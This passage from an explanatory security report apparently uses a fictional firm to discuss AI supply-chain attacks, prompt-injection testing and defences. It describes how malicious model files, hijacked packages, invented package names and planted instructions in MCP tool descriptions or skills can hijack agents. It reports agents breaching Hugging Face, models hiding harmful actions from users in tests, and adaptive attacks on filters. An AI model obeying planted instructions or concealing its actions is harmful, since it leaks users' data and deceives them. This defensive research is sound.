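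The checks a company can run depend on its access to the model and data. According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), defences applied after training need the model's weights and a small set of clean data. Brackwell has both for its ranking model. It rents its main model and has no access to the weights or training data, so it can only ask the developer what checks the developer ran.

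### Treating the model as untrusted

Because none of these checks can rule out a backdoor, Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to treat the model as untrusted and to design the application so that an attacker who controls the model's output can do little harm. For the agent in the study by Hu and colleagues, that could mean running commands on an isolated machine that can't reach unknown websites, so that the download would fail even when the backdoor is triggered.

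Brackwell can limit its ranking model to ordering documents that the employee is already allowed to open. A backdoor could still push a misleading contract to the top of the list, so the assistant should show Ines which document it used. The main model needs a tighter limit on sending mail, whether the bad instruction comes from a stranger's email or from something the model learned years earlier.

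## Compromised model files, packages, tools and skills

Brackwell can restrict what its ranking model does once it is running, but some model files can run an attacker's program as soon as somebody opens them. Attackers can also get in through the packages and tools around the model.

| Component | Where Brackwell gets it | What an attacker who compromised it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | A large AI developer hosts it and rents out access | Read the assistant's context and choose its answers and tool calls |
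| Ranking model | A public repository, then a contractor | Run code when Brackwell loads the file, or change which documents rank first |
| Packages that run the agent | Public package registries | Run code with the application's access, and steal its passwords |
| Mail tool | A software vendor, through MCP | Copy or alter mail, and put instructions in the context |
| Skills, if Brackwell adds any | A marketplace, or another company | Put instructions in the context, and supply scripts for the agent to run |

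Brackwell can ask the main model's developer for a fixed version that won't change without notice, and it can protect its account's access key. It has more control over the other components because it receives most of them as files or text.

### Model files that can run code

Many developers save a model's weights with pickle, a Python format that can store almost any kind of object. Pickle can do this because the file contains instructions for rebuilding the object:

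1. The loading program reads the instructions in order.
2. One kind of instruction names a function and has the program fetch it.
3. Another kind has the program call that function with values from the file.
4. The program returns whatever object these steps produced.

A legitimate file uses the function calls to rebuild tables of numbers, but an attacker can name a different function, such as one that runs commands on the computer. The command then runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the file, before the model has received any input. The rest of the file can hold a working model, so its answers may seem normal.

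The safetensors format avoids this by leaving out the instructions. A file begins with the length of its header. The header lists each table's name, type of number, dimensions and position in the file, and the rest of the file contains the numbers. A table with 1,000 rows and 768 columns of 16-bit numbers should take 1,536,000 bytes, so the loader can check the sizes before copying anything into memory. The format has no way to request a function call, so an attacker would need a bug in the loader to run code through a safetensors file.

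Some libraries offer a restricted loader that reads pickle files but accepts only functions on a short list. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has used one by default since version 2.6. This is much safer than ordinary loading, but a developer can switch it off to make an old file work, and a mistake in the list could let an attack through.

A safe file format for the parameters doesn't make the whole download safe. A model with an unusual design may come with Python code that the loading library runs if the developer allows it. Many language models also come with a chat template, a small program that formats conversations for the model. Someone who altered the template could add a sentence to every conversation without changing the model's parameters. The parameters themselves can also contain a backdoor, and storing them in the safetensors format doesn't remove it.

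For the ranking model, Brackwell could require safetensors from the contractor and refuse any accompanying code. If only a pickle file exists, an engineer can convert it on a computer that holds no passwords and has no network connection, then move only the converted file to the company's server.

### Uploads to a model repository

Public repositories let almost anyone publish a model. An attacker can copy a popular model, alter it and upload it under a similar name, or take over a trusted publisher's account. If a publisher closes an account and the repository lets someone else register its name, existing programs that download the model by name could start to receive the new owner's files. Download counts don't help much in choosing between two copies, since an attacker can automate downloads.

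Brackwell also depends on the repository's security. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the industry. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company published a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Two summaries, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, give more detail.

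| What | Did the agents reach it? | Did they alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' models, datasets and applications | They read five datasets that appeared to relate to security tests | Hugging Face found no tampering |
| Internal database | They read it | Hugging Face found no changes from the machines it examined |
| Credentials | They obtained several, including one secret object that held 136 keys | Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected ones |
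| Source code | They reached some repositories and gained permission to write | Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits or workflow changes |
| Published packages and container images | They had write access to the systems that produce them | The published files matched the expected hashes |

The write permission should concern Hugging Face's customers most, because an intruder with a different aim might have used it to tamper with software that thousands of companies install. The company found no sign that the agents had used it to alter a release, but noze pointed out at the time that its findings had no independent forensic confirmation.

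A company that had recorded the hashes of its models before July could check its copies without relying on Hugging Face's investigation, but one that began recording them afterwards could only detect later changes. Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Brackwell would have had to include any token its contractor used, because someone who stole a token with upload rights could replace the ranking model under the contractor's name.

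### Hijacked packages

Suppose the packages that run Brackwell's agent include LiteLLM, which lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry of Python packages. Both versions used the real project's name, so checking the spelling would not have exposed them.

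LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, traced the attack to Trivy, an open-source security scanner that the company ran whenever it built its software. Their understanding a few days later was as follows:

1. LiteLLM's build process didn't fix the version of Trivy it used, and it picked up a compromised copy.
2. Every stage of the build shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The compromised scanner could read them.
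3. The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) likewise traces the uploads to an access token exposed through Trivy. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded the files straight to PyPI, so the malicious code never entered the project's public source code. A customer who reviewed that source would not have found it.

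According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.7 hid the code in the part of LiteLLM that runs as a gateway server. Version 1.82.8 also installed a type of file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if the user's program never called LiteLLM.

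That second file also had a bug that, according to Trend Micro, led to the attack's discovery. The file started another Python process, which read the same file and started another, until the computer crashed. Trend Micro suggests that better-written malware might still be stealing passwords unnoticed. That is speculation, but nothing in the published accounts indicates that a routine check would have found the malware as quickly.

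Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to British health organisations, reports that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the upload at 10:39. LiteLLM published scripts for finding affected builds, but their default search window ends at 12:44. Someone who changed the date but not the times would miss the last 54 minutes of the period that NHS Digital gives. LiteLLM's written advice to check any installation made before 16:00 is safer.

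The number of victims is also uncertain. lilMONSTER (2026), a security company summarising PyPI's report, reports more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions of LiteLLM and another package, Telnyx. A single company's automated builds may account for many downloads, and a download doesn't prove that anyone's passwords were stolen.

The next PyPI package the attackers compromised was Telnyx, which adds telephone functions to programs. They released two malicious versions on 27 March, three days after the LiteLLM attack. Datadog Security Labs links both attacks to a campaign that had already compromised Trivy and several other software suppliers. Credentials stolen from one project could let the attackers into the next, so an attack on a supplier that Brackwell had never heard of could reach it several steps later.

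LiteLLM removed the two versions with PyPI's help, replaced its credentials and hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. It compared 20 earlier releases with their source code and found them clean. On 30 March it published a new version using a rebuilt release process that separated the stages of the build. Installing the new version did not protect passwords that the malware had already stolen from customers. Datadog Security Labs recommends treating every credential on an affected machine as exposed and checking the machine for anything the attackers left behind.

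Brackwell might not even have known that it used LiteLLM, because the package can arrive as a dependency of a dependency, such as in an agent framework or an MCP server. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* reports that 2,054 of the 2,337 packages that directly depend on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. Package authors have a good reason to accept a range of versions, since two packages that require different exact versions can't work together. The company that assembles the final application therefore has to set exact versions itself.

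### Packages that a coding model invents

A model that writes software can recommend a package that doesn't exist. For example, it may suggest a plausible name for a package that reads invoices when no real project has that name. Normally the installation fails and the developer looks for something else.

An attacker can turn the mistake into a supply chain attack by asking coding models common programming questions, collecting the package names they invent, and registering one that comes up repeatedly. The installation then works for the next developer who receives the same suggestion. If a coding agent installs packages by itself, a developer may never look at the name.

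This differs from older attacks that rely on a person mistyping a popular package's name. A spelling check compares a name with well-known ones, so it can miss an invented name that resembles none of them. Successful installation doesn't show that the model was right, because anyone can register an unused name. A developer should look for the project's source code, publisher and earlier releases, and be suspicious of a package that appeared last week but supposedly solves a common problem.

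Brackwell could let its coding agents install only packages that an engineer has approved. A person would review requests for anything else. This would slow the work a little at first, but most projects reuse the same packages.

### MCP servers and skills

The assistant uses Brackwell's mail tool through an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools to an agent. The server supplies the tool descriptions for the model's context and carries out the calls the model requests.

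Unlike an ordinary package, an MCP server can do harm through its description as well as its code, even if the assistant never calls the tool. Suppose Brackwell adds a calendar tool whose description contains an instruction to include an extra recipient on every email. The assistant could follow it and leak messages through the legitimate mail tool. In the mail vendor's logs, each leak would look like a normal request from Brackwell. An investigator would have to check the description of every tool in the context, including those the assistant hadn't used.

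Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, writes that an agent can't tell a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one. The survey lists this as one of three "production incidents", but describes only what such a server can do and names no victim. Among 116 papers, Chu found none with a defence against attacks that build up across several sessions and target the wider ecosystem of tools and suppliers. The survey included only 18 papers on defences and largely excluded vendors' reports, so it may have missed defences that companies have.

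A skill is a package of instructions for a particular kind of work, often with scripts and reference documents. The agent usually sees a short description of each skill first and loads the full instructions when a task seems to need them. Brackwell might install a skill for preparing purchase orders, with a page of rules and a script that fills in the company's form.

Scanning the script wouldn't be enough to approve the skill, because its written instructions could include a step to download a program from an outside website during set-up, or to send a copy of each order to an "archive" address. An antivirus product may treat the instructions as just a text document. They are also harder for the model to reject than instructions in a stranger's email, because the user installed the skill so that the agent would follow them.

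Both kinds of component can change after someone has approved them. A vendor that hosts its own MCP server can change a tool's description between connections, without Brackwell installing anything. The server could also give an auditor one description and Brackwell's staff another. Or the vendor could change only the code behind the mail tool, so that it copies every message to an outsider while its description stays the same.

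### Seven checks, in order

Brackwell should begin with an inventory, because it can't pin the version of a component it doesn't know about. The later checks also depend on the earlier ones.

| Check | What it can detect or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Components that nobody approved, and whether a newly reported attack affects the company | Hidden behaviour in a listed component |
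| 2. Version pinning | Updates that nobody chose to install | A bad version that the company has pinned, or a new file under an old version number |
| 3. Hashes | Any change to a file since someone recorded its hash | Anything already wrong with the file at that time |
| 4. Signatures | Files that someone without the signing key made or altered | A stolen key, a dishonest publisher and hidden behaviour |
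| 5. Scanning | Known malware, known vulnerabilities and suspicious instructions in model files | New or disguised code, many malicious instructions in plain language, and backdoors in parameters |
| 6. Isolation | Unexpected network connections or attempts to read files during a trial | Behaviour that begins later, or that misuses access the component needs |
| 7. Re-approval after change | New descriptions, permissions or owners | Changes on a vendor's server that leave the visible parts alone |

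**Inventory.** A software bill of materials lists the packages in an application, including those that other packages require. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and their origins. For the ranking model, Brackwell should record the original publisher, the exact revision, the contractor's training data and the hash of the finished file. An agent also needs entries for its tools and skills, with their descriptions and permissions. Chu has published a format for agent inventories and a program that checks whether an entry follows it. The build process should produce the inventory automatically, because a list that staff wrote once and never updated would be of little use during an attack like the one on LiteLLM.

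Pinning makes an application install the exact dependency versions its developers chose. It protected users of LiteLLM's official container image on 24 March. Users who had not pinned LiteLLM and asked for the newest version could receive the malware.

Pinning also stops the application from receiving security fixes. Dholakia and Jaff plan to add a waiting period before adopting new versions, which gives others time to find problems. A delay of one day would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM. But a delay only helps if somebody finds the problem in the meantime. A bug that crashed other people's computers helped expose the LiteLLM attack, and other attacks won't always have one. Brackwell also needs a way to install an urgent fix sooner, after an engineer has looked at it.

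**Hashes.** A version number doesn't identify a single file, because one release can contain several files for different kinds of computer. Until recently, someone with stolen credentials could add a malicious file to an old release on PyPI, and a program that pinned only the version might accept it. PyPI's Seth Larson announced in July 2026 that the registry now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (quoted in Willison, 2026). PyPI knew of no attack that had used this weakness. A recorded hash protects against it whatever the registry's rules are, because the new file would have a different hash.

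As with the image datasets, a hash can't expose tampering that happened before the hash was recorded. If Brackwell had first installed LiteLLM on the morning of the attack and recorded the hash then, the malicious file would have passed every later check.

A publisher signs a file by using a private key to produce a short code, called a signature, from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. A valid signature doesn't show what the file does or what a model learned in training.

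After the attack, LiteLLM began to sign its container images so that users could detect a fake release even if somebody stole its publishing credentials again. This works only if the thief can't steal the signing key from the same place. According to noze, the agents in the Hugging Face breach obtained a key for signing identity tokens and could then make valid tokens.

Users also need to obtain the right public key. LiteLLM recommends downloading its key from a specific commit, which nobody can alter without changing its identifier. A release tag is easier to read, but someone with enough access could move it to a commit with a different key.

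**Scanning.** A scanner can search a pickle file for suspicious function calls before anyone loads it, and can check packages against lists of known malware. It helps to scan the finished package as well as the source, because in LiteLLM's case only the package contained the malicious code. Even then, the scanner may inspect different files from those the user installs. PyPI found that uv, a popular installer, could unpack a specially made archive differently from many other Python tools. PyPI now rejects such archives and has no evidence that anyone exploited the difference.

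Trivy's part in the attack shows that a scanner is also a dependency. It can read and examine files without having the passwords used to publish them.

**Isolation.** Brackwell can test a new package or model on a separate computer with fake credentials and log every network connection. A summary tool that contacts an unknown server fails the test. The company should also keep production components separate so that the ranking model can't read the mail tool's password. Isolation won't stop a malicious mail tool from reading messages, because the tool needs access to them to send them.

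**Re-approval.** Brackwell can save the full text of each tool description it approves and compare it with what the server supplies at every new connection. If the text has changed, the application should disable the tool until someone has read the change. The reviewer can approve a spelling correction in a minute, but should call the vendor if a new sentence says where to send copies of email. Brackwell should check skills in the same way, including any documents that their instructions tell the agent to fetch.

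To detect changes hidden on the vendor's side, Brackwell has to monitor what the tool does. The agent's log records the recipients the assistant requested, and the company's mail server records where each message went, if the tool sends mail through it. If the assistant requested one recipient and the server delivered to two, the mismatch would suggest that the tool was responsible, even if its description hadn't changed.

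## Measuring how often attacks succeed

Even if Brackwell approved every model, package and tool it uses, its assistant could still follow instructions in a stranger's email. To find out how often that would happen, testers attack the assistant and usually report the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. Testers differ on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success, so the same model can score 0.5% in one test and 63% in another.

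### A procedure for testing an agent

1. Fix the threat model: who the attacker is, where he can place text, what he knows about the system and how many times he can try. Brackwell might start with a stranger who can email any employee but can't see what the assistant does with the message.
2. Choose the tasks and the harmful goals. The tasks should resemble what staff really ask for, including vague requests such as "deal with this morning's mail". Ordinary software should be able to check each harmful goal, for instance by looking for the contract in a test mailbox.
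3. Run the tasks with no attack. This measures how much ordinary work the assistant completes, and how often the "harmful" result happens by itself.
4. Run fixed attacks, a published set that stays the same for every system. They are cheap, and they can reveal that an update has made the assistant weaker.
5. Run adaptive attacks, in which a person or a model attacks the system with its defences switched on and revises the attack after each result. Keep some tasks back, so that the final rate comes from tasks the attacker hasn't practised on.
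6. Report attack success together with usefulness and false alarms.

Testers are most likely to skip the third step. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks meant to make a model approve a change to a program. One model approved 13% of the changes without an attack and 34% under the simplest attack, so more than a third of the apparent successes would probably have happened anyway.

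The final report needs at least four rates. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, use the first three in this table.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attacked runs that reach the attacker's goal ÷ all attacked runs |
| Clean utility | Attack-free runs that complete the user's task ÷ all attack-free runs |
| Utility under attack | Attacked runs that complete the user's task ÷ all attacked runs |
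| False alarm rate | Harmless actions that the defence stops ÷ all harmless actions |

An assistant that refused to send any mail would have a very low attack success rate, but its user would stop using it. Measuring performance on ordinary tasks exposes this kind of defence, but those measures also need a stated unit. In *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a defence tested on 123 ordinary tasks interrupted 9 of the agent's 899 tool calls. That is 1% of calls, but if each interruption fell in a different task, it affected 7% of tasks.

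### AgentDojo and the NIST experiments

Many tests build on AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank, each with tools for an agent to use. The tester pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill described in a file, with an attacker's task, and places the attack in data that the agent reads while working. If the agent completes the attacker's task, it counts as hijacked.

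AgentDojo comes with a set of prewritten attacks and normally tries each one once. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined what such a test can miss. CAISI experimented on an agent running an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

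CAISI's staff first fixed bugs in the scenarios and added more serious goals, including running a program from an untrusted address and sending all of a user's files to a stranger. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, they then wrote new attacks for this model, practising on some of the workspace tasks and measuring success on the others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team had not designed them for.

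The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% had mainly shown that it could resist attacks people already knew about.

CAISI also tried each attack 25 times for five attack goals, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Some were far easier to achieve than others, so testers should publish a rate for each. The percentages describe a 2024 model and are out of date, but later testers have kept finding the same two effects.

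### The 2026 public competition

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a three-week public competition in indirect prompt injection with a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools (18), write software (15) or operate a computer through its screen (8).

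In each scenario, the participant could read a conversation already in progress and insert text in one place, such as the body of an email. The participant knew which harmful action to aim for. Each attempt was one chat, in which the model read the inserted text and took a single turn, possibly with several tool calls. The participant then decided whether to submit the result for judging.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer hid that anything was wrong. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent mail. The attacker wants the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the answer for concealment and sometimes for other criteria, such as whether it gave a false explanation.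 Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven checked only the action, and two checked only the answer.

Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios for Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published rates leave out four scenarios from a pilot round. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools (4.8% of attempts), followed by agents that operate a screen (3.1%) and agents that write software (2.5%).

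The concealment condition makes these rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the check on its answer. Only 24% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed that check, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its reported attack success rate. If the assistant sent a contract to a stranger and then told Ines, Brackwell could respond sooner, but the stranger would still have the contract.

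Gray Swan later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of those collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester therefore learns little about a strong model by showing that it resists attacks developed on a cheap, weak one.

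Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use. Participants knew more than a real attacker normally would, and they put more effort into some models and scenarios than others. The 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity. Most models ran with their intermediate reasoning switched off, and the organisers asked vendors to turn off their filters. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, although the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

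The researchers call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. That is reasonable in terms of how much the attackers knew, but a good attacker could succeed more than 0.5% of the time, because that figure averages over every failed idea and every beginner. When the researchers reran attacks that had already succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model, so someone who bought one of those attacks would have much better odds than 1 in 200.

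### Longer tasks in INFUSE

The competition gave each agent one turn. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) instead tested complete command-line jobs, such as fixing a program or setting up a server. It paired each of 40 jobs with whichever of 56 attacks suited it, and hid the malicious instructions in file names, file contents, settings, program output and archives. Each attempt was one complete run of one job with one attack.

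Across 19 models and 26,220 runs with no added defence, the average attack success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the runs, with individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average was 15.4% when software checked for traces such as a stolen file or an altered password.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the 3.2% attack success rate, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues say the figure should not be read as evidence of resistance. Its rate was 11.4% by the software check. GPT-5 had a rate of 26.3% and still completed the user's job in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated the planted instruction as another step in the job.

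The researchers also compared the judge's verdicts with people's. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the single judge scored 0.53. It tended to miss successful attacks, so the 19.6% success rate may be too low. A panel of three models scored 0.92.

### What developers publish

Some developers now include attack success rates in system cards, the documents on testing that they release with a new model. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's July card for an indirect prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. The figures give the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a set number of attempts.

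| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |

Anthropic published this comparison of its own models with its competitors', so independent confirmation would be useful. Still, the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between two versions of Opus is a large improvement on the same test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a web browser. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the rate is zero. If the true chance of success were 1% in each scenario, a tester would still see no successful attacks in 129 scenarios about 27% of the time.

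Results vary widely with the kind of agent. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that attacks on a restricted coding agent failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a single-attempt rate of 7.03% in a coding environment against an adaptive attacker, or 2.09% with safeguards. The two cards may have used different attacks or set-ups, so the higher coding figures for Opus 4.8 don't establish that it is more vulnerable than Opus 4.6.

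TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed into a chat rarely succeeded in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, while attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If k attempts don't affect one another and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

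1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

A stranger can make 100 attempts by sending one email to each of 100 employees. At the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 39%. At the highest rate, 8.5%, the chance for 10 attempts is 1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or about 59%.

The formula is useful for a first estimate, but it holds only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Its estimates can be compared with the results of several tests that measured repeated attempts directly, including one of Claude Opus 4.5 described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

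| Test | Rate at 1 attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, probably because the average hides large differences between cases. Suppose an attack always works in five of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 95. The success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a hundred, but the formula predicts 99% after a hundred. More generally, if each case has its own fixed chance of success, putting the average chance into the formula never underestimates the success rate and usually overestimates it.

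An attacker who learns has the opposite effect, because he can drop what failed and build on what nearly worked. His fiftieth attempt may be far better than his first. In the competition, successes against several models rose faster at certain points, possibly because participants had found an effective method and reused it. A defender can also learn, for example by blocking a sender after the third suspicious email.

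Brackwell's 100 employees all use the same assistant with the same settings, so an email that fails with Ines will probably fail with her colleagues, and one that works on her may work on dozens of them. The chance of at least one theft could therefore be lower than 39%, but each theft could do much more damage. Brackwell can account for both by measuring success at 1, 10 and 100 attempts instead of calculating it, and by recording how many mailboxes each successful email would have compromised.

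Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempted attacks. He credited AI developers with making these attacks much harder, but wrote that the failures didn't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail. He still wouldn't deploy a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

### How a measurement can mislead

A defence can stop every attack in an existing test and still fail against attacks adapted to it. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, on an AgentDojo agent running GPT-4o-mini. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded. The researchers then had another model rewrite the attack up to six times, giving it only each version's success rate, and the success rate rose to 28.0%. Other researchers had already broken twelve published defences with stronger adaptive attacks.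 The rewritten attacks sometimes did worse than the standard one, mostly against weak defences, so testers should run both.

Testing a model without the software around it can miss faults in either one. Zhao and colleagues set up OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, on a real server with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. They ran 169 attacks once on each of five models, and the overall success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 15 attacks sent through group chats worked on every model, probably largely because OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in the group with the user role.

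Those 15 group chat attacks account for most of the 18 that succeeded against Opus 4.6. Brackwell's assistant doesn't read group chats, so the email results would be more relevant to the company. One of 50 malicious emails succeeded against Opus 4.6, compared with 10 of 50 against GPT-5.3-Codex.

Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of job and attack that had succeeded in their own test software and replayed them, with the same models, in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of that drop may be chance, since an attack can fail when repeated in the same software. But the ranking of the models also changed, so a ranking from one agent may not hold in another.

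Tests can also understate how often attacks succeed when their texts are too short or their requests too precise. Attacks on Meta SecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had success rates near zero on earlier benchmarks, where the text was usually at most a few hundred tokens long. In *LongPIBench*, a simple attack hidden in a full-length research paper succeeded every time. Precise requests also make an agent look safer than the vague ones a busy user is more likely to write. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let the content determine the action, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request.

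Comparing rates with different units is the easiest mistake to make, because the numbers all look alike. Here are five published rates for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Share of all attempts in the competition that met the conditions for success |
| 2.5% | Share of 2,679 attacks, each of which had already beaten at least one model |
| 4.7% | Success of a single attempt with what The Decoder calls a "very strong" attack |
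| 35.1% | Share of competition scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded |
| 63% | Success within 100 attempts on the benchmark that gave the 4.7% |

A vendor and its competitor could honestly quote the first and last of these figures, respectively. If Brackwell compared the 0.5% with another model's 20.0% within 15 attempts, the comparison would be unfair, because the 0.5% counts single tries by people of all skill levels, while the 20.0% is the chance of at least one success in 15 tries on a different benchmark. Before using any of these numbers to choose a model, Brackwell should ask each vendor for the success rate of the same attacks, over the same number of attempts, on an agent that can read and send mail.

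## Training models and adding filters to resist injection

A vendor can lower attack success rates by training the model to treat outside text differently, or by adding a filter that catches malicious text before the model acts on it. Both defences depend on what a model has learned, so a good test result covers only the attacks tested.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, the least resource-intensive method, needs no training. The application alters all untrusted text so that the model can recognise every part of it. The developer explains the alteration in the system prompt and tells the model not to obey anything written that way. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three versions at Microsoft in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*.

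| Version | What happens to a supplier's email | Attack success on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | A marker goes before and after it | Fell by about half, from about 60% | An attacker who knows the marker can forge the end of the email |
| Datamarking | A marker replaces every space | Fell from about 50% to 3.1% | Text without spaces escapes the marking |
| Encoding | A standard code such as base64 replaces the whole text | Fell to 0.0% for summaries | Weaker models misread the code |

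These figures are now only of historical interest because they come from 2023 models and a very simple attack. Each of the 1,000 test documents contained an instruction to answer with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the keyword instead of a summary, so a model that produced both passed. Hines and colleagues saw the same trends when they counted successes more loosely.

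Datamarking had no measurable cost on four language tests. Encoding badly reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy but had little effect on GPT-4's.

An application can choose a new random marker for each request to prevent forgery. If the marker has five symbols, each chosen at random from 30, an attacker has about one chance in 24 million (30<sup>5</sup>) of guessing it. But the attacker doesn't need the marker if the model follows instructions in the marked text anyway.

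Spotlighting is meant to mark text so that the model can tell where it came from. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested it with a marker inserted every eight characters and found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attack's trigger. The researchers expected it to work poorly in some languages. The marks may therefore garble an attack more than they label it. If so, an attacker could look for wording that still works with the marks inserted.

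### Training a ranking of sources

OpenAI's ranking of system, developer, user and tool messages has an effect only if the model has learned to follow it. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, described how OpenAI first trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to do so:

1. For instructions that agree, they took a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", split it into parts and put the parts in different roles. They trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
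2. For instructions that conflict, they put an attack in a lower-ranked role and trained the model to answer as if the attack weren't there.
3. For web pages, they trained a second model to write the attacks, rewarding it whenever it misled the first.

Resistance to attack improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, though this result is also dated. The model also refused or ignored harmless requests more often in two tests designed to resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

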